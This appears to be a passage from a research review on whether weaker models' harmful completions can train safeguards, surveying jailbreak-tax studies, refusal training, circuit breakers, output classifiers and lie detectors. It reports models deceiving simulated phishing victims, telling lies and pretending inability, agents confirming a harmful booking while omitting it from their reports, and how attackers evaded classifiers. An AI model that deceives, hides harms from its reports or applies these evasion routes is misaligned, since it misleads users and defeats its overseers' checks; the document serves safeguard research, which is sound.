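*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two pairs of models on questions that both models in the pair answered unsafely. This is close to the comparison needed for borrowed completions, because it excludes differences in how often each model complies. One pair was DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. The other was Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it trained to reason like R1.

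Two reward models rated the reasoning models' harmful answers as more helpful, and the researchers found those answers more detailed and better structured. The models in each pair are closely related and about the same size, so later training alone can evidently change harmful answers substantially. This strengthens the concern about using early checkpoints to generate harmful answers. However, reward models often favour long, well-organised answers, so their scores don't show that the extra detail was correct.

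In another test, the models tried to deceive a simulated victim over several turns of a phishing conversation, and Llama 3.3 graded their skills from 0 to 5. R1 averaged 2.89 and V3 averaged 2.17. The gap was widest for persuasion, at 3.78 against 2.58, and small for building rapport, at 1.86 against 1.70. Much of this skill is in how the model responds to the victim, which a preference pair with a single prompt and a single answer can't show. OpenAI's o3-mini attacked in only 5% of conversations, and all but one of these attacks began only after several prompts, so its first reply would have looked safe.

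Reasoning models also write out their reasoning, which older models' completions don't include. On a set of jailbreak prompts, 33.2% of R1's final answers were safe, but only 18.9% of its reasoning was. R1 sometimes worked through harmful content in its reasoning before refusing in its final answer. Training against a 2023 model's answers gives the target model no examples of this failure.

### Degraded answers from strong models

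A strong model can also write a poor harmful answer because of the method someone used to get past its refusals. Nikolić and colleagues call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. To measure it, they made models treat harmless maths and biology questions as forbidden. They did this with an instruction to refuse the topic, with fine-tuning, or by rewording maths problems to mention dangerous things. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers that got through:

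$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

For example, Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. If it correctly solved 47% of the problems it answered under a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax (the relative drop in accuracy) would be about 50%.

Fine-tuning the refusals away or filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. Attacks in which another model rewrites the request reduced it by as much as 92%. How often a jailbreak got past refusals didn't predict how much it reduced accuracy. The loss was about as large for the 405-billion-parameter Llama as for the smaller Llama models.

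Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found a different pattern in newer models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly on biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its maximum reasoning setting.

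The two results may be compatible, because the studies used different jailbreaks. Most jailbreaks in the Claude study hide the request in a cipher, which stronger models are better at decoding, and none needs another model to rewrite the request. Nikolić and colleagues told their rewriting model to leave the question itself intact, but it may still have lost or distorted details that even a very capable target model can't recover.

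Jailbreaking degraded Opus 4.6's answers, but they still scored higher on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5's did without a jailbreak, although only Opus had the maximum reasoning setting. A jailbroken frontier model may therefore be a better source of realistic harmful answers than a somewhat weaker model that complies freely.

Harmful answers that a developer gets by jailbreaking the target model are probably fairly realistic for factual requests but may understate what the model can do in long technical work. Across all the Claude models, jailbreaks lowered performance by an average of 12.0% on questions that mostly test recall and 21.8% on graduate-level science questions that need more reasoning. In a preliminary agent test, some of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. AgentHarm, an earlier agent benchmark, found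 little loss, but it used only one jailbreak.

Changing the weights can also lower quality. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models to stop refusing, and the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions usually fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Refusal ablation, which edits the weights to suppress refusals without further training, had little effect on quality. This difference didn't appear in the multiple-choice scores. Copies of Llama tuned to comply wrote the harmful answers used in decoupled refusal training and the DOOR experiments, so those answers may have been somewhat worse than the untuned models' own.

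### How far behind weaker models are

A "weaker" model can be years or only months behind the frontier. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of 2023 could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience. In 2025, the best models began to complete tasks that typically need more than ten years of experience. The best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. Alpaca, the source of much public safety data, was well below the best models of 2023.

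Current open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are much closer to the frontier. The same report puts the gap at four to eight months, based on external data. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two leading Chinese models with closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 roughly matched the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months.

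The gap was wider on long tasks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with a model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also released seven months before it and was not a leading cyber model. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or planning ability. If the pattern is general, though, a recent open model could write realistic examples of the early stages of an attack but not the later ones.

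A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability if the frontier has just moved quickly. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it doesn't claim that open models will match them on the same schedule. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a later evaluation by the British and American institutes found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. AISI's results don't support conclusions about chemistry, biology or persuasion.

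Still, researchers who need harmful completions can use more capable models than the small ones from 2023. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused AISI's short cyber tasks only occasionally, and repeating the request a few times got past the refusals. It cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, on tasks that both solved reliably. Uncensored models are also becoming more capable. 10a Labs reports that at least one company sells an uncensored version of GLM 4.7 Flash, an earlier model in the GLM series.

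### Harm in a sequence of actions

Some harms come from a series of actions that each look innocent, so a written answer can't represent them. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 tasks of this kind for AI agents that operate a computer. In one, the agent receives an email request to book a spa session for a client. The session's page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and the client's record shows that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither the request nor any single screen is harmful, but confirming the booking would be harmful.

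Each task has a harmless version, for example with the tub at 32 °C. Another version states the danger in the user's instruction. Server logs record what the agent booked, so the results don't depend on a judge model. The table gives selected results in percent.

| Model and setting | Harmful action, danger only across screens | Harmful action, danger stated by user | Harmless twin completed |
|---|---|---|---|
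| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 45.8 | 50.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, no thinking | 91.6 | 10.9 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high thinking | 47.3 | 1.6 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, no thinking | 70.9 | 16.9 | 94.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, high thinking | 17.5 | 1.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low thinking | 3.6 | 0.0 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low thinking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.4 |

These tasks are hard to turn into ordinary preference pairs because the click that confirms the booking is the same in the harmful task and its harmless version. Training against that click alone would teach the agent to avoid a legitimate action, so the training example has to include the pages the agent saw before clicking.

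A weak model is also a poor source of such examples. UI-TARS, a computer-use model with 7 billion parameters, did less harm than the larger models did when they ran without thinking, but it failed to finish 40% of the harmless tasks. Some of its apparent safety therefore comes from being unable to complete tasks. A run in which the agent gets stuck on a form shows little about how a capable agent causes harm.

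Capable agents often failed even though they could identify the danger. When Zhou and colleagues showed models the same pages with thinking turned on and asked whether to go ahead, their answer was to stop in 90% to 97% of harmful tasks. As agents, the models still carried out 18% to 51% of the harms. In 81% to 87% of its harmful runs at the default thinking setting, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 noted the conflict in its reasoning before confirming the booking. Its final report usually didn't mention the problem, so a dataset of final answers would miss the failure.

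SEAM measures accidental harm when the user means well, so its rates don't show how often agents would help with deliberate misuse. More thinking also made the agents safer, because it helped them connect the facts. With a deliberate attacker, more ability may make agents less safe. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) compares how well models did travel planning, financial writing and coding with how often attacks on them succeeded. Models that produced better work were also more likely to take harmful actions.

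### Which harms depend on capability

The table sorts harms by how much a stronger model is likely to add. Much of it is inference, because few studies compare weak and strong models' harmful answers to the same requests.

| Harm | What a stronger model adds | How well a weak model's text represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse and hate speech | Little beyond polish | Probably well |
| Phishing and other scams | Persuasion and adapting to replies | Fairly well for a first message, poorly for a conversation |
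| Dangerous facts | Fewer errors | Fairly well for one fact, worse when many have to be right |
| Expert technical help | Solving unfamiliar problems and correcting mistakes | Probably poorly |
| Long agent tasks | Completing the task | Poorly, and a single written answer can't represent it at all |

The evidence for the first row is indirect. An insult doesn't have to be accurate or contain specialist knowledge. Lin and colleagues found that people widely use uncensored models for hateful content and sexual role-play. But people also use them for malicious code, where capability matters more, so popularity doesn't show that a weak model's text is as good as a frontier model's.

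One category can also include requests that vary widely in difficulty. "Malicious code" could mean a small change to a known script, which a weak model might handle, or an exploit for a difficult vulnerability. Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model in that comparison, but it couldn't complete the hardest levels of the exploit test. A dataset labelled "malicious code" could therefore contain thousands of examples without including any that only a frontier model can write.

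The row on expert help needs a caveat, because a better written answer doesn't necessarily help someone do more harm. AISI reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But in a randomised trial published in February 2026, novices with access to mid-2025 language models were not significantly more likely to complete a set of laboratory biology tasks than novices with only the internet. Novices may lack the practical skill to use good advice, or may not know what to ask. The trial doesn't show how much the same models would help a trained biologist, or whether newer models would help novices more.

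## Which safeguards depend on realistic harmful completions

Whether a weak model's harmful answers are good enough examples depends on how the safeguard uses them. A model that refuses as soon as it reads the request never writes any harmful text, but a classifier that checks answers as they are generated has to recognise whatever harmful text a frontier model can write. No experiment seems to have compared the same safeguard trained on a weak model's harmful answers and on a strong model's, so the verdicts in the table rest mostly on indirect evidence.

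| Safeguard | What it learns from the harmful completion | Loss of robustness if a weaker model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing from the prompt | Very little | Unlikely for openly harmful requests |
| Stopping partway through an answer | What a harmful answer looks like before it is finished | Plausible, not shown |
| Circuit breakers | Which internal states go with harmful text | Plausible, not shown |
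| Output classifiers and reward models | Where harmful text ends and harmless text begins | Partly shown: reliability varies with the author, but nobody has isolated the effect of a weak one |
| Safe-completion training | How much detail is too much | Unlikely in the target's own samples, plausible in the model that grades them |

### Refusing from the prompt

Refusal training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training changed the next-token predictions of Llama and Gemma models much more over the first few tokens than later on. Even a pretrained model with no safety training will usually continue safely if its answer begins with a stock refusal phrase, so training can make a model look safe just by making such phrases likely. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and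 Usability* (2025) likewise treats the opening tokens of a refusal as a learned shortcut that steers the rest of the answer.

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* counted where refusals began in answers to 800 prompts from six kinds of attack. Two Llama 3 models almost never started refusing after the first five tokens. Llama 3 8B Instruct refused within those tokens 478 times and later only twice. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the counts were 441 and two.

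A model chooses its first token from the prompt alone, and a weak model can supply a realistic compliant opening to train against. Reasoning before answering probably doesn't change this much. In an example that Yuan and colleagues published, o3 considered the safety policy in its reasoning and concluded, before it began its answer, that it had to refuse. Using a weak model's completions is therefore unlikely to reduce robustness much for openly harmful requests.

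The same evidence shows why this safeguard isn't enough. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) criticises the assumption behind it, that a well-aligned model will always refuse immediately. An attacker who gets the model past its opening words meets little resistance after that. Better harmful completions wouldn't help if training used them only to strengthen those opening words.

### Stopping partway through an answer

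Decoupled refusal training teaches the model to break off later. Each example has a harmful request *x*, a safe answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a harmful answer *y<sub>l</sub>*. In the notation used for DPO, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,\,y_{l,<k})\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry}\mid x,\,y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

The first term cuts off the harmful answer at a random point *k* and trains the model to continue with the safe answer. The second term raises the probability of the word "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer. A harmful answer of 400 tokens therefore trains the model to change course at one position in the first term and at 400 in the second.

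The harmful tokens serve only as context. Unlike DPO's loss, this one doesn't directly raise or lower their probability, so it doesn't matter how improbable they were under the target model. The method's success depends on whether the training generalises from these examples to harmful answers the target has partly written itself.

The table shows attack success rates in percent for the pretrained Llama 3 70B after different kinds of safety training. People judged the answers.

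| Type of attack | Standard refusals | Random cut-off only | "Sorry" at every position only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request hidden in a coding task | 86.0 | 88.0 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| Automated rewriting of the request | 76.0 | 78.0 | 36.0 | 24.0 |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 41.0 | 35.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Role-play with harmful examples | 51.5 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Text completion outside the chat format | 95.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
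| Automated search for a working prompt | 74.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |

The average fell from 70.6% with standard training to 8.8% with both terms, and the average score on three helpfulness tests barely changed. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, which Meta had already trained to be safe, the average fell from 34.9% to 2.2%.

These are some of the best results available for harmful text from a much smaller model. The researchers tuned that model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on 330 malicious questions with answers. GPT-3.5 then improved the grammar of the model's harmful answers, varied their vocabulary and removed any safety warnings. GPT-3.5 also wrote the safe answers, so the safe and harmful answers probably differed less in style than text by two unrelated authors would.

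The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the same safe and harmful answers. Averaged over five of the attack types, attacks succeeded 57.3% of the time after standard refusal training, 51.2% after a further round of DPO and 9.6% with the decoupled method. DPO and the decoupled method used the same harmful answers, so the source of those answers can't explain the gap between them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, because its data also included 60,000 ordinary helpfulness pairs and only about 5% of the pairs were for safety.

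Nobody repeated the training with harmful answers from the 70-billion-parameter model, so we can't tell whether those answers would have reduced the 8.8% figure. The trained model nearly always refused before it gave any harmful steps. This suggests that most of the protection came from recognising the early part of an answer, where a small model's text is probably fairly realistic. Long technical answers are harder. If each step of a frontier model's answer looks like ordinary chemistry or programming, an 8-billion-parameter model may never have written anything similar for the trained model to learn from.

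Vague examples could also make the model stop too often, because a vague harmful answer is presumably harder to tell from a harmless discussion of the same subject. With the decoupled method, the refusal rate on requests that only look harmful rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 such requests to the training data brought it back to 18.0%, but the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The experiment doesn't show whether more realistic harmful answers would have reduced the problem.

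Another approach relies less on harmful completions written by other models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's recognition of harm gets stronger as its answer gets longer, but shows clearly only at certain tokens. These include the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. Inserting them partway through an answer brings out this recognition and triggers a refusal more often than checking the prompt alone. If this also works on frontier models, they may already be able to recognise harm in their own partial answers, and training would mainly have to make them act on it.

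### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers work on the model's internal states instead of its words. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, call their main method representation rerouting. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself while both process the same text. On harmful text, training pushes the two sets of internal states apart until they are unrelated. On harmless text, it keeps them close together. With *h* for the internal states at chosen layers, *y<sub>l</sub>* for harmful text and *z* for text the model should handle as before, the loss is

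$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \cos\big(h_{\text{ref}}(y_l),\,h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big) + c_r\,\big\lVert h_{\text{ref}}(z)-h_\theta(z)\big\rVert$$

The cosine is 1 when two sets of states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weights (*c<sub>s</sub>* and *c<sub>r</sub>*) on both. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The resulting model tends to produce meaningless text when it starts to write a harmful answer.

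At the start of training, the cosine is 1 for every harmful text, regardless of who wrote it, much as the DPO loss starts at log 2 for every pair. A language model's internal states depend only on the tokens so far, so training on another model's text reaches the same states the target would have if it had written that text itself. The risk is that a frontier model's harmful answers produce other states, which a weak model's text never evokes and training doesn't change.

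Zou and colleagues write that the mechanism's quality "largely depends on how precisely the data can elicit the targeted representation". A model with strong refusals may not enter a harmful state when given a harmful request followed by a harmful answer, so they added harmful answers with the requests removed. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, this lowered the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%. So how harmful text is presented can matter even when its author stays the same.

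An unnamed uncensored model wrote this text, and training on it worked well for target models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The average success rate across plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. The success rate of attacks that supply the opening of the answer fell from 84.9% to 3.3% on Llama. Llama also refused 6.2% of a set of harmless requests, up from 2.2%.

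The same data worked for a simpler safeguard called a probe, a small classifier that reads the target's internal states and stops the answer if they look harmful. The simplest version reduced Llama's average over plain requests and four kinds of attack from 32.6% to 9.0%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. The probe had been trained on the uncensored model's text, but under attack it was reading text that Llama had written itself, so its training carried over fairly well. However, the attackers didn't know about the probe and weren't trying to evade it.

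An experiment by Zou and colleagues comes closest to testing how the content of the training text affects protection. They divided the harmful text into six categories and trained a separate version of Llama on each. Each version resisted requests in its own category well, but how well it resisted requests in other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to its own. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of category.

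If a change of subject can weaken the protection, a change from vague advice to expert procedure might too. A frontier model could therefore plausibly lose robustness, but the uncensored model that wrote the completions and the target models were all well below the frontier, and the method's tests covered only single-turn conversations.

### Classifiers that read the answer

An output classifier is a separate model that reads an answer as the guarded model writes it and can stop the answer partway. Realistic examples matter most for this safeguard, because it can't rely on the guarded model's tendency to refuse. If it misclassifies a fluent, expert harmful answer as legitimate science, the user gets the answer.

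Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how a frontier developer builds a safety classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model writes requests in these categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the texts and add known jailbreak techniques to make the data more varied.

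This avoids two of the problems with borrowed completions. The model that writes the harmful text complies without a jailbreak, so no jailbreak lowers the text's quality. The same model also writes the harmless text, so the classifier can't get the labels right by recognising the author. The method is clear evidence that Anthropic has used a helpful-only model to generate harmful completions for a safeguard, though for a separate classifier and not for Claude's refusal training.

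The output classifier learns to predict, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, one method that would get detailed answers to nearly all of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of trying, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives. A later version, which refused far fewer legitimate requests, blocked more than 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

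The tests also depended on competent harmful answers. For each question, a model listed the specific technical points that a useful answer would contain, and a grader counted how many the attacker had obtained. The kind of vague answer a weak model writes would have scored poorly, so these results measure dangerous detail better than a count of non-refusals would.

### Does it matter whose answers the classifier has seen?

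*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) has the most direct evidence that the model that wrote an answer can affect how well a safeguard works. It tested existing safety classifiers on answers from different models under jailbreak attacks. The classifiers' accuracy and the reliability of their stated confidence both varied considerably between models.

The training data may explain this. The Aegis-Guard classifiers were trained on Mistral's answers, and the Llama Guard classifiers on answers from Meta's internal Llama checkpoints. WildGuard and two HarmBench classifiers were trained on answers from a more varied set of models, and they handled answers from different models better. But these classifiers also differ in other ways, including their developers and the rest of their training. The comparison also doesn't sort the models that wrote the answers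 by capability, so it can't show whether classifiers trained on weak models' answers miss more harmful answers from strong models.

The same concern applies to reward models, such as the one in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, that learn from some models' harmful answers and then score a different model's answers.

Evidence from Anthropic's next system suggests that other weaknesses can matter more. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers got around the earlier design in two main ways. They either scattered the parts of a request through a harmless context or had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the question. Training the output classifier on more realistic harmful answers wouldn't necessarily help in the second case, because the output alone didn't show what the disguised words referred to.

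The solution was a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. Cunningham and colleagues kept the earlier method of producing training data and compared how often attackers found a serious vulnerability in each design. A vulnerability counted as serious if the attack got more than five of eight questions answered in enough detail. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The rate roughly halved, although two successes are too few for a precise estimate.

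Both the old input classifier and the new classifier were versions of Claude Haiku 3.5, and the new one guarded the much stronger Claude Opus 4. A classifier can therefore work well even if it is weaker than the model it protects, probably because recognising a dangerous procedure is easier than writing one. But experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for a later version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort.

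Attacks also change the text that the classifier has to judge. Two attacks on the earlier design reduced Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. A frontier model's answers under such an attack may therefore contain as many errors as a weaker model's, so weak completions may be more realistic than they look. But the two attacks reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that do less damage.

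The final system adds probes on the guarded model's internal states and flags only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. This is the strongest evidence that a frontier-scale safeguard can work when a helpful-only model writes its harmful examples. There is no comparable result for a safeguard trained on Alpaca's answers, so it is unknown how much the choice of model to write the examples contributed.

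### Lie detectors trained on the model's own lies

If safety classifiers fail on new material mainly because the target model didn't write their training text, training them on the target's own text should largely fix the problem. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on lies. Earlier lie detectors had transferred poorly between types of lie, and one explanation was that they had learned from lies the model would not have told.

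Hopkins and colleagues asked open models a question neutrally to find out what they believed, then asked again under pressure, for example by giving the model a role with a reason to mislead. They treated an answer that contradicted the stated belief as a possible lie. GPT-5, with access to the correct information, then reviewed these candidates and removed the borderline cases. This produced about 200,000 labelled examples across 12 settings and eight model families, including false statements of fact, pretended inability, agreement with a user's mistake and false explanations of the model's own reasoning.

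They then trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, using about half the types of lie and keeping the rest for testing. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random truthful answer, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than the same model could do with a good prompt and no training.

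Combining more types of lie in training didn't improve transfer. Most of the gain came from the first 400 examples and was limited to the trained types. The detectors transferred only between settings that looked alike. A detector trained on one kind of pretended inability recognised another kind, but one trained on false statements of fact did poorly on role-play. Much larger models did better without this training, with Qwen3-235B reaching 0.98 to 0.99 when asked directly.

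Using the model's own text therefore wasn't enough, because the detectors still learned the outward form of the examples, much as a refusal-trained model might learn a weaker model's style. This suggests that a safeguard trained on the target model's own harmful completions could still miss kinds of harm that aren't in the data. Hopkins and colleagues also expect that harm detectors might fail on new types of harm, though they didn't test any.

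Authorship may still matter despite this result. The main experiment didn't compare otherwise identical detectors trained on the model's own lies and on borrowed ones, so borrowed lies might have done even worse. The labels were also uncertain, and the GPT-5 check changed about a quarter of them. Lies are probably also a harder case than dangerous instructions, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, which the text may not reveal, while the danger in a set of instructions is in the text itself.

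### Grading how much an answer gives away

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, depends more on the content of harmful answers than plain refusal does, because it judges the answer rather than the apparent intent of the request. OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour used to depend on whether the user was asking for advice on wrongdoing. The newer policy restricts answers that would make a harmful act materially easier, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. General information is often acceptable. For example, the policy allows a broad overview of common car theft methods but not detailed instructions.

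Some of the vague answers that weak models wrote and annotators marked as unsafe might now count as acceptable. A developer who used them as negative examples would train the model to avoid answers that the policy permits. A capable model's answer to the same request is more likely to contain the detail that the policy forbids.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, which had learned to refuse, although those models differ in many other respects. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

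In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and made little difference to safety on other requests. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful.

The remaining failures were less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A simple attack success rate would not show this difference. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automatic grades. They rated half as many answers from GPT-5 Thinking as clearly unsafe as from o3. In the controlled comparison, the reduction was a third.

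These results support grading the model's answers over training it simply to refuse. They don't show that harmful answers from weaker models made refusal training less effective, because the experiments don't vary the source of the harmful text. The target learns from its own sampled answers in the reinforcement-learning stage, so text from weaker models is unlikely to make that stage less effective.

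The grader is the weak point because the reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, so a mistake about safety can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose an expert, dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a careful overview scores 0.6 and 1. The dangerous answer's reward is 0.09 and the overview's is 0.6, so training favours the overview. But if the grader has only seen clumsy harmful answers and gives the dangerous answer 0.8 for safety, that answer's reward rises to 0.72 and training makes it more likely. A more capable target model can more often write harmful answers that get the same inflated safety score.
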